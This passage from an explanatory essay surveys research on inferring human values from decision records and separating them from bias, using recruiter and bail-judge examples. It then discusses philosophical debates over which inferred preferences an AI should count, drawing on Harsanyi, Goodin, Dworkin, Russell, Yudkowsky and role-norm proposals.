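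Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a similar relationship holds more widely under certain conditions. They describe a reward function by a set of numbers, θ. They then define D as the average difference between how the person actually behaves and how the model predicts they would behave if it knew their true reward. The expected error in the inferred reward has an upper limit:

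expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

The constant c reflects how quickly the model's fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. If c is 0.5, reducing D from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.4. A more accurate model of human behaviour therefore lowers the limit on the error.

The main condition is that people respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, though they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They prove that without it, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and they consider such a change unlikely in practice.

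Hong and colleagues tested the more hopeful result on simulated people with biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and on ten real people who played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a model that imitated the players and mixed it, in growing proportions, with a model of near-optimal play. The more closely the mixture resembled the real players, the more accurately the researchers could infer the pad's position.

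These results are encouraging, but the researchers needed the true reward to calculate D, and they had it because they already knew where the pad was. An analyst who is still trying to discover what a person wants cannot calculate D, and cannot rely on the model's success at predicting behaviour instead. A model that wrongly attributes the recruiter's extra point to dislike will predict her shortlists just as well as one that correctly attributes it to a mistaken belief.

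Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models of human behaviour can tolerate. The model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. The Boltzmann rationality model assumes that people make mistakes but choose better options more often. It can still identify the best course of action when people's behaviour differs from its exact predictions, as long as the best option is always their most frequent choice. This condition holds for a recruiter whose moods occasionally lead her to reject a good applicant, but not for one who rejects every woman with a total of 5.5 because of a mistaken belief. The second recruiter's usual decision about these women is wrong.

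Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the resulting errors could be. They scored the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. The discount rate is how much less a person values a reward for having to wait for it. If an analyst's assumed rate is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, the point at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

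A reward function could give 950 points for entering a room and deduct 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who values points one step away at 95% of immediate points, the deduction counts as 950 and cancels the gain, so the room has no effect on their behaviour. At 94%, the deduction counts as only 940, and each visit brings a net gain of 10 points, which outweighs everything else the person cares about if that is worth only a point or two. An analyst who watched the person with the 95% rate could never tell whether their reward function contained such a room, but the room would greatly change the behaviour of a machine that used 94%.

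Few people's values are likely to include huge rewards and penalties that happen to cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results might disappear if analysts excluded such reward functions, but the analysts would have to be sure they weren't excluding the true one. The results show that the standard methods can fail, but not that they usually do.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure errors, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite actions. If one gives a good applicant a score of 0.001 and the other gives −0.001, only the first favours hiring the applicant. They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

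*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. If a reward function close to the true one would explain a person's behaviour, a machine can learn a reward that works about as well in new situations as the person's own, so a small mistake stays small. But a machine that learned from a slightly prejudiced recruiter could still be slightly prejudiced, because the guarantee is only that it will do about as well as the person.

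Changes in behaviour may provide further evidence of a person's values. Most methods assume that a person's behaviour stays the same, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. A recruiter who underestimates women might relax her standard for women as she sees them succeed, while one who dislikes them might not. But a recruiter might also relax her standard because she has a new manager.

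Approximate models have already proved useful for some everyday choices. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps improved its recommended routes by 16–24% by inferring travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. However, travellers mostly choose routes to suit themselves, and a navigation service would need to leave out few of their reasons.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case where developers did correct for a bias. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when a lower one would suit them better, and developers improved their rankings by allowing for this habit. They could do so because researchers had tracked people's eye movements as they read the results, which provided evidence of the habit independent of the clicks.

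## Methods for separating values from bias, and what each assumes

To separate the goals behind decisions from the errors and prejudices that also shaped them, methods need data or assumptions beyond the decisions themselves, as the correction for search clicks did. Some use additional data, such as what happened after each decision. Others rely on an assumption about how people go wrong or what a fair decision would look like.

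### Building known biases into the inference

An analyst who already knows how people tend to err can build those errors into the inference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. They wrote a program that acts as a person with given preferences, beliefs and weaknesses would. They then used a record of someone's actions to find which combinations of the three would make those actions likely.

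To model temptation, they used hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way values $110 tomorrow at only $55 today, and so would rather have $100 now. But the same person would prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). Such a person plans to wait for the larger reward, then abandons the plan when the smaller one is close.

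In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. The program can explain her route by inferring that she preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation. If it does not assume she knew about the nearer branch, it can also infer that she wanted doughnuts all along.

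In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by a long detour that avoids the temptation. The program put the probability that this person really preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 human participants agreed. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as random noise. The comparison shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that they are correct, since the diner was fictional. Agreement with human judges would be even weaker evidence of correctness if the bias were prejudice, because the judges might share it.

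The method works best when different biases produce different patterns of behaviour. Temptation grows as the doughnut shop gets closer, which helps to distinguish it from simply liking doughnuts. But dislike and mistaken belief can produce the same pattern in the recruiter's shortlists, so the program's answer would depend on how likely the analyst considered each explanation beforehand.

A known bias can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two nearby rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference to an observer, but only if the observer knows that the person is an optimist.

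### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to model a person's planner, which turns goals into actions. One version learned from 7,000 tasks in which the researchers knew the person's goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. Another version, given no known goals, began with a planner trained to act optimally, then adjusted the planner and the goals together until they fitted the behaviour. Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

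The test used simulated people who moved around small grids, looking for good squares and avoiding bad ones. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and some also made random errors. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would collect by acting on the goals it had inferred.

| Treatment of biases | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
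| Assume that people act optimally | 67.0% |
| Assume that people make only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and goals together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because nothing outside the behaviour guided that version towards the right goals. It still predicted behaviour better. For simulated people who planned optimally, it predicted 72.4% of their actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. These percentages are hard to interpret because several actions were often equally good, but they show that a model can predict people well and still be almost useless for working out what they want.

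Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned imprecisely. Goals inferred with an exact model of an optimal person were worth 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for those inferred by the version that learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of the time.

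Neither version would be easy to apply to the recruiter. Learning from known goals would require past decisions whose motives somebody had already established. Assuming that her choices are nearly optimal could make matters worse, because a consistent preference for men would look more like something she wants than like an error.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that people start out making mistakes but improve. In one version, the person's average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero over time. The paper proves that some methods can then infer the person's preferences, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. But a recruiter might not improve, because she never sees how well the women she rejected would have done.

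### Inferring how people weigh mistakes

A doctor who treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack reveals little about her values, since any doctor would do the same. If she treats a patient with a 20% chance of having one, an observer learns something about how she weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that such uncertainty makes it possible to infer values that obvious decisions don't reveal.

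Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). A doctor who minimises the expected cost therefore treats the patient when

q ≥ c

If she starts treating patients at a probability of 0.2, then c is 0.2, and she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

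An analyst who knows each patient's probability can look for the point c at which the doctor's decisions switch. Finding c to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, takes about ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions, where p is the density of patients near c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If every case is obvious, no patients are near c, and no number of decisions is enough.

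The method still works if the doctor is imperfect and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, provided the analyst knows this. Under further conditions it works even if the analyst does not know which facts she ignores, though it then needs many more decisions. But Laidlaw and Russell show that if the analyst assumes only that she is close to optimal, without specifying how her decisions fall short, c could remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

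They also propose estimating c separately for different groups as a test of fairness. Suppose a loan officer approves men who have at least an 80% chance of repaying, but requires 90% from women. He appears to consider a default four times as bad as a lost good loan for men and nine times as bad for women, which looks like taste-based bias. However, the method assumes that he knows the true probabilities. If he underestimates every woman's chance of repaying by ten percentage points, he will make the same decisions while considering a default four times as bad as a lost good loan for both men and women.

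### Testing whether beliefs could be accurate

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) shows how to test the assumption of accurate beliefs by checking whether any preferences could explain a judge's bail decisions if the judge's predictions were correct on average. Rambachan applied the test to individual judges in New York City.

The analyst first decides which facts might affect what a judge wants and which affect only the judge's predictions. For example, the analyst might allow that judges may be harsher on one race, but assume they care about earlier missed court dates only as evidence of risk. Among defendants of the same race, a judge with accurate beliefs should then release those below some level of risk and jail those above it.

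Suppose a judge releases some defendants with one type of record, and 40% of them miss court. The judge also jails some defendants of the same race with another type of record, of whom at most 30% would have missed court. Releasing the first group implies that the judge tolerates a risk of at least 40%, but jailing the second implies a limit of 30% or less. No consistent preference explains both decisions, even if the judge noticed useful information about the defendants that is not on file.

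The analyst can work out the 30% limit from the decisions of more lenient judges, because New York's judges receive similar mixes of defendants. Suppose those judges release 90 of every 100 defendants with the second type of record, and nine miss court. Even if all ten jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be at most 19 in 100. If the stricter judge releases 50 of 100 similar defendants and four miss court, at most 15 of the 50 jailed defendants would have missed court, which is 30%.

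By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. Their beliefs differed too little between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. Rambachan estimated that using an algorithm only for these extreme cases could improve results by up to 20%, on a worst-case measure that combined missed court dates and detention. Replacing the judges entirely could make results up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to each harm.

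The test's result depends on which facts the analyst initially assumes can affect a judge's preferences. If every recorded fact could affect them, some set of preferences would explain any pattern of decisions. But if a judge releases young defendants because jail does them more harm, an analyst who assumed that age matters only for predicting risk could mistake this mercy for a forecasting error. A judge who passes the test may also still be prejudiced, because the test deliberately allows for different standards for different races.

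### Reweighting biased decisions

Another approach corrects the training data before a model learns from it. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that correct labels exist and satisfy a chosen definition of fairness. They also assume that the decision-makers tried to be accurate, so that the biased labels are as close to the correct ones as the size of the bias allows. They prove that a developer can then compensate for the bias by giving some records more weight, without changing any labels.

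For applicants with a test score of 5, the recruiter shortlisted 50 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women. Suppose the correct rates for men and women are equal. If each shortlisted woman counts three times as much as each rejected woman, the 25 shortlisted women balance the 75 rejected ones, and the model predicts a 50% shortlisting rate for women, the same as for men. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm finds such weights by repeatedly training a model, measuring the remaining gap and adjusting the weights.

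How well the weights correct the bias depends on its form as well as its size. With the same weights, the predicted chance of being shortlisted for a woman who scored 4.5 would rise from 12.5% to 30%, still below the 37.5% for a man with the same score. For a woman who scored 5.5, it would rise from 37.5% to about 64%, slightly above a man's 62.5%. This happens because the recruiter subtracts a fixed number of points from women's scores, whereas the weights multiply their odds of being shortlisted by a fixed factor.

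The clearest test used images of handwritten digits, for which Jiang and Nachum knew the correct labels. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An ordinary model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of new images correctly, compared with 96.2% for one trained with the new weights and 97.9% for one trained on the correct labels. But they had set their method to assume that 2s should make up 10% of the images, and an employer doesn't know what share of applicants is suitable.

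The benefits are harder to judge on real data. When the task was to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000, reweighting cut the measured violation of equal selection rates from 0.117 to 0.004. The error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%, but the researchers had to measure errors against the original labels, which they assume are biased.

Requiring equal rates means either assuming that the groups are equally suitable or deciding to treat them as if they were. If the recruiter's extra point reflected better information, reweighting would remove a correct adjustment.

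A later method changes the labels themselves. *FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) reports that its corrections were right 86.7% of the time on synthetic data, compared with 71.9% for a simpler method. Jiang and Nachum had avoided changing labels partly because a court might regard it as training on falsified data.

### Removing unfair causes

Race or sex can affect a decision in several ways, and an institution may object to only some of them. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) discusses a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which reports need a visit from a caseworker. If staff treat otherwise identical families differently because of race, race directly affects the decision, which is clearly unfair. Race may also be associated with behaviour that predicts abuse, and an agency might consider it acceptable to act on that behaviour.

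The method requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect which others. Users mark the paths through which race should have no effect. The method then looks for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the recorded data among those in which race has no effect along those paths. Finally, it searches for the decision rule that would produce the best outcomes in that world.

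New families still come from the real world, so the rule cannot simply use their recorded race and the facts that race has affected. It has to average over possible values of those facts or replace them with values drawn from the fair world. This discards some useful information. In a simulation, the fair rule produced an average outcome of 6.10, which was better than the 4.82 from the existing decisions but worse than the 7.22 from the best unrestricted rule.

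Nabi and colleagues also used records of 5,278 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. They treated a high score as a decision to jail someone and allowed race to affect decisions through prior convictions. For most settings, the fair rule produced a smaller racial gap in jailing than the unrestricted rule but did not eliminate it. As in Rosen and Culotta's test, bias in earlier arrests could still affect decisions through the defendant's record.

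The results also depended on a value judgment that the data did not supply. When Nabi and colleagues treated releasing someone who reoffends as more than three times as bad as jailing someone, both rules jailed more people than the COMPAS scores did. A related method in *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) limits unfair differences in the effects of decisions rather than in the decisions themselves, so its users must specify which effects matter.

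### Trying to outperform human decisions

Choosing how much accuracy to give up for fairness is difficult, partly because definitions of fairness can conflict. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) avoid setting the trade-off by hand. They assume that human decisions roughly reflect the desired balance but contain errors, and train a model to beat as many sets of those decisions as possible on every measure of accuracy and fairness at once.

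The comparison of models with human decisions used four measures: the overall error rate, and the differences between groups in selection rate, in error rate, and in how often a selection or rejection turned out to be correct. A model that was more accurate than a set of human decisions but had a larger gap in selection rates would not count as better.

The researchers had no real human decisions to test this on, so they produced 50 substitute sets of decisions for each of two datasets by running existing fairness algorithms, in some cases after randomly changing 20% of the labels and group memberships. Their model beat 96–100% of these sets on all four measures. The best existing method in each test beat 42–100%.

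The substitute decisions came from algorithms designed to be fair, so this was a favourable test. Real decision-makers may not be trying to be fair. If loan officers' approval rates for equally qualified men and women differ by 30 percentage points, a model with a 29-point gap could be fairer than the officers and still be unacceptable. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be fair enough if the people it learns from were not well-intentioned.

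### Asking different questions

Researchers can also collect new judgements instead of relying on old decisions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same thing differently depending on whether they are asked about a fact or a rule. For example, a moderator might agree that a comment is rude but not that it breaks a rule against rudeness, perhaps because someone had provoked its author. Training a model on answers about facts and then using it to enforce rules therefore introduces an error.

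Asking directly about the rule avoids this problem, but it assumes people apply the rule in good faith. Even then, a moderator who dislikes a politician may sincerely believe that comments from the politician's supporters break the rules more often.

Questions about facts can also narrow down the reasons for a decision. Suppose an employer asks the recruiter how well she expects a woman with a total of 5.5 to perform. If the recruiter answers 5.5 but would still reject the woman, dislike or a reward from her manager could explain the extra point. If she answers 4.5, she either holds a mistaken belief or has better information.

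The employer could then hire some of the women the manager would have rejected. If she expected them to perform at 4.5 and they perform at 5.5, her belief was mistaken. If they perform at 4.5, she knew something that was not on file. To distinguish dislike from the manager's reward, the employer could end the reward and see whether she relaxes her standard. Together, these steps would separate all four explanations if she answers honestly and the performance ratings are fair, but they would cost far more than using her old shortlists.

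### Comparing equally qualified people

For some purposes, a decision's motive matters less than its result. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "unjustified" disparities, meaning differences in how decisions treat similarly qualified members of different groups. A disparity counts even if no one intended it or considered group membership.

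Risk-adjusted regression compares people with similar estimated risk or qualifications instead of adjusting for every recorded fact, because adjusting for too much can hide a disparity. For example, a recruiter might reject everyone who listed a women's club. An analyst who compared only applicants with the same club membership would find no difference between men and women, even though the rule excluded women for a reason unrelated to the job.

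With an imitation model, an auditor can compare predictions for thousands of equally qualified men and women, or change the entries on a single file, as Collier did at St George's. Both checks can reveal a disparity, but not the motive behind it. If the estimates of qualifications come from biased ratings, the comparison between men and women will be wrong about who is equally qualified.

### Checkable assumptions and moral choices

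| Method | Assumption that separates values from bias | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The analyst has listed the right kinds of bias | Partly, if there is independent evidence of what people want |
| Shah and colleagues | People plan alike across tasks, and either some goals are known or people are nearly optimal | Partly, in tasks with known goals |
| Laidlaw and Russell | The decision-maker knows the true probabilities | Yes, with data on beliefs and outcomes |
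| Rambachan | Some facts affect predictions but not preferences | Partly, though motives are hard to observe |
| Jiang and Nachum | Correct labels would satisfy a chosen definition of fairness | Only if there is an independent measure of correctness |
| Nabi and colleagues | The causal graph is right, and the marked paths are unfair | Partly for the graph, but not for which paths are unfair |
| Memarrast and colleagues | The decision-makers meant well, and the measures cover what matters | Partly for their intentions, but not for what matters |
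| Balagopalan and colleagues | People asked about a rule apply it in good faith | Partly, by comparing answers across similar cases |
| Jung and colleagues | The estimates of qualifications are right, and only qualifications justify a difference | Yes for the estimates, given good outcome data, but not for what justifies a difference |

An employer can check whether a recruiter's predictions about women are accurate by hiring some of the women the recruiter would reject. But no experiment can establish whether a court should count convictions that partly reflect biased policing, or how many people it should jail to prevent one missed court date. Those are moral choices, even when the method treats them as program settings.

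It is easy to confuse the factual assumption that judges care about a defendant's age for its own sake with the moral assumption that they should.

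## Which of the inferred preferences should count

Suppose a machine solved every inference problem described so far and correctly found that the recruiter demands the extra point simply because she wants fewer women hired. This taste-based bias is one of her actual preferences, and whether a machine should help her satisfy it is a moral question.

A good answer would leave out the recruiter's dislike of women but keep a judge's mercy, although the two can look much the same in a set of records. Suppose the judge in the earlier example jailed the safer of the two defendants and released the riskier one, who was the only carer for two small children. Both the judge and the recruiter went against the predictions because of what they wanted to happen to somebody else.

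### Leaving out antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, judged policies by how well they satisfied people's preferences overall, but he did not count every preference. According to the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*, he excluded "sadism, envy, resentment or malice". The political philosopher Robert Goodin writes that everyone's preferences count, but not necessarily all of each person's preferences. His *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, which reprints his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", quotes Harsanyi's argument that we care about satisfying other people's preferences because we sympathise with them. Harsanyi reasons that sympathy cannot oblige us to help a sadist cause suffering, however many sadists there are and however much they would enjoy it.

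On this view, the recruiter's wish for good staff counts, but her dislike of women does not. The judge's mercy is a form of sympathy, so it clearly counts too.

A recruiter who favors men without ill will toward women is a harder case. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) describes a white man who is pleased when Black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, because he identifies with them more readily. A recruiter who felt this way about men could produce the same shortlists as one who disliked women, but her preference doesn't clearly fit anything on Harsanyi's list. Harsanyi also accepted that people give more weight to their friends and family than to strangers.

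The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Chang examines, would exclude more. He thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, and not external preferences, which concern what other people get. This would exclude both the recruiter's favouritism and her dislike, but also the judge's wish to spare the children. The merciful decision could still win, because the carer's own wish to stay at home and the children's wishes would still count.

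Goodin distinguishes output filters, which rule out certain decisions, from input filters, which leave certain preferences out of the count. A rule that half of every shortlist must be women is an output filter. A machine that obeyed the rule but still chose according to the recruiter's preferences might shortlist the women least likely to get the job. More generally, Goodin points out that perverse preferences can still influence the choice among the options an output filter allows. He also thinks that an institution insults people by counting a degrading preference at all, even if it then blocks the result.

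Either filter needs a normative assumption about what to exclude, which the recruiter's behaviour does not provide. Dworkin called it double counting to include external preferences. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that ignoring them is "undercounting", because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang points out that Dworkin's description persuades only those who have already decided that such preferences should not count, although he ends up excluding them too.

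Goodin would take as much of the standard as possible from people's own preferences. The recruiter may wish that she did not dislike women, as an addict may wish not to want a drug. She may also accept a rule that nobody's sex should count against them, because someone else will one day decide on her own application. But members of a secure majority may never need such a rule. Goodin admits that mutual restraint cannot explain why they should protect a permanent minority, and that people would fail to filter out some "principled malevolence" from their own preferences.

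Beyond that point, excluding a preference does depend on an outside moral standard, but so does including every preference. The rule that all preferences count equally is itself a moral standard, and it isn't found in the recruiter's shortlists. Hart's objection therefore gives no special reason to keep the recruiter's dislike.

### Weighing everyone's preferences

Stuart Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine can learn what bad people want without adopting those preferences. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that the machine would seek to satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing goals of its own. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says a machine would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for every person on Earth. He contrasts this with "putting in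 values", which he describes as the mistake to avoid.

Such a machine would infer that the recruiter wants fewer women hired and that the women want jobs. Because it must weigh everyone's preferences, it would not simply do as the recruiter wished. An imitation model, by contrast, gives the applicants' wishes only the weight the recruiter gave them.

Weighing the preferences would often defeat prejudice. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a woman, her presence is worth −3 to the recruiter, and the job would otherwise stay empty. The machine would hire her, and four people with the recruiter's feelings would be needed to outweigh her preference. The philosopher R.M. Hare defended utilitarianism similarly, arguing that critics had to imagine fantastically strong hatreds before the theory would favour persecution. Chang replies that critics can keep the hatred at a realistic strength and increase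 the number of people who share it.

Hare's defence is weaker still when people compete for the same job. If a man and a woman each value the job at 10, their preferences cancel out, and the recruiter's dislike decides who gets it, even if that dislike is worth only 1. Chang makes a similar argument about marginal cases, in which counting intolerant preferences could be enough to favour an illiberal policy.

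A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *help understanding preferences and evil* objected that Russell's principles do not deal with evil. If law and ethics limit what a machine learns from preferences, then behaviour is only one of several sources of guidance. Russell considers giving less weight to motives such as envy. That would answer the objection, but it would again mean excluding some preferences, which requires a standard for choosing them. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, he also concedes that nobody yet understands well enough how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

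### The people the record leaves out

Weighing everyone's preferences requires data about everyone, but decision records are mostly about the people who made the decisions. A recruiter who has judged 5,000 applications has revealed her standards in detail. A woman she rejected may appear only once, and her file shows little about her wishes except that she wanted the job enough to apply. Women who never applied because they had heard that the firm seldom hired women do not appear at all.

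Suppose two rejected women have identical files. One has three other offers, so the job was worth only 4 to her. The other has been out of work for a year, and it was worth 16 to her. A model that estimates 10 for both is right on average, but its estimates do not show which woman the rejection hurt more. Even a complete set of outcome labels, such as job performance and loan repayment, would not show this, because they measure what the employer or the bank gets rather than what the applicant loses when refused.

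Gaps in the record can also lead a model to undervalue leniency. A bail file may not mention the defendant's children, let alone what they want. If the judge learned about them at the hearing, the decision to release the defendant may be the only evidence of their interests in the data. A model that treated this decision as the judge's personal taste, and gave it the weight of one person's preference, would leave out the children's interests altogether.

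Russell could reply that he never proposed to learn everyone's preferences from one employer's files. The model of each person could draw on the rest of that person's life, and he notes that Facebook already keeps records on more than two billion people. An employer could also ask applicants what the job would mean to them, though they would have a reason to exaggerate. More data would help, but Facebook still misjudged which friends' posts users wanted to see in their News Feed. Applicants would also have to reveal much more about themselves to a system whose owner had just rejected them.

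### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to ask whether the recruiter would stand by her preference if she understood it better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed a version of this test as the initial goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

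Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an invented man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. Similarly, a recruiter with a mistaken belief about women really wants the best staff. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and is rationalising. It would also find that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his decision would horrify him if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as something Fred wants.

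A recruiter who believes in fair treatment and would be ashamed to discover that she demands more of women does not want the extra point in this sense either. The standard for excluding it is her own, which avoids much of the difficulty with Harsanyi's list. The judge's mercy would still count if the judge approved of it after reflection, but leniency that came from a good mood or from a defendant's resemblance to the judge's son might not.

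Harsanyi's more modest proposal, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, is to count the preferences people would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He also explains how some unreasonable attitudes arise. Someone with good reason to resent a bad teacher may, many years later, resent a stranger for having a similar accent. If the recruiter's dislike of women began with one bad manager, she might lose it once she saw where it came from.

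Another recruiter might be convinced, after long thought, that women should not do certain jobs. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who observes that people can hold this view without believing that women are worth less than men. Such a recruiter may have all the facts and no wish to change, so reflection would not remove her prejudice.

Yudkowsky's proposal addresses the case of a single stubborn recruiter, because it extrapolates everyone's views together and allows for what people would learn from one another. There is some evidence that discussion changes people's views. Goodin describes Thai village meetings where people's votes on public works differed substantially from what they had said beforehand, and the community's interests became more important as the discussion went on. But the villagers were deciding on matters such as where to build a road, so the example does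 not show whether discussion would lead people to give up a prejudice they all share.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that if only 20% of people turned out to care about being good to others, the other 80% might vote to exclude them. He calls this "a real possibility". He refuses to prevent it with a list of rights because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he suggests that a trusted person might inspect the predicted result and switch the machine off if it was terrible. He also points out that anyone who thinks humanity is too nasty to trust is judging it by a standard that came from a human mind, which is true but does not show that the better standard would prevail.

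An employer faces a more immediate problem, because it has the recruiter's shortlists but no way to know what sort of person she hopes to become. Yudkowsky himself warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If an employer overrules the recruiter, it would be more honest to tell her that it disagrees than to claim it knows what she really wants.

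### The norms of the role

An employer often doesn't need to work out what the recruiter wants, because it hired her to find good staff, not to decide how many women should work there. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a system that serves someone in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. A screening tool would follow the standards of good recruitment, and a general-purpose assistant those of a good assistant.

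Nobody would then have to weigh the recruiter's dislike of women against the applicants' wishes, because a recruiter may not act on that dislike. The preferences that remain are close to legitimate value as defined at the start. Whether mercy is among them depends on the court. Where the law lets judges consider hardship, a system that advises them should consider it too. The system should not consider hardship under the New York bail law described earlier, which recognised only the risk of missing court, even if most people would want the carer sent home.

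Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still use preferences as evidence. They argue that people who compare a chatbot's answers during training are mostly judging whether the answers meet a standard such as harmlessness, rather than choosing answers for themselves. A machine can learn roughly what the standard is from these judgements. But the recruiter's old shortlists contain the extra point, so an employer would need other evidence, such as written job criteria, the law, or the views of people it has asked directly about the rule.

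Those sources are also human products. A firm's written criteria for a good engineer might include an unbroken career, which counts against women who took time off to raise children. Chang mentions American laws that barred Black people from living in white neighbourhoods and banned interracial marriage. A machine that followed the norms of a public official's role would have enforced these laws until the Supreme Court ruled against them, in 1917 for housing and 1967 for marriage. Norms can also change after a machine has learned them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their target when developers collect the data, while people and the world keep changing. The standards of a role would go out of date too unless developers kept updating them.

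One argument for role norms is that people can read a written standard, argue about it and change it, unlike a preference that a recruiter keeps to herself. Courts have sometimes corrected the law in this way. In Palmore v. Sidoti (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a divorced mother's marriage to a man of another race did not justify a state in denying her custody of her child. The court accepted that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

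The same principle would apply to a recruiter who has nothing against women but says that the firm's clients prefer men. A machine that followed the court's principle would ignore the clients' prejudice. If it instead added up everyone's preferences, it would have to include that prejudice, which could outweigh the interests of the women who applied if there were enough clients.

Role norms offer less guidance outside well-defined jobs. Recruiters and judges have written duties, but people disagree much more about what a good general-purpose assistant should do when a user asks for help with something prejudiced. The broader a model's role, the more its designers have to decide for themselves which preferences it should serve.
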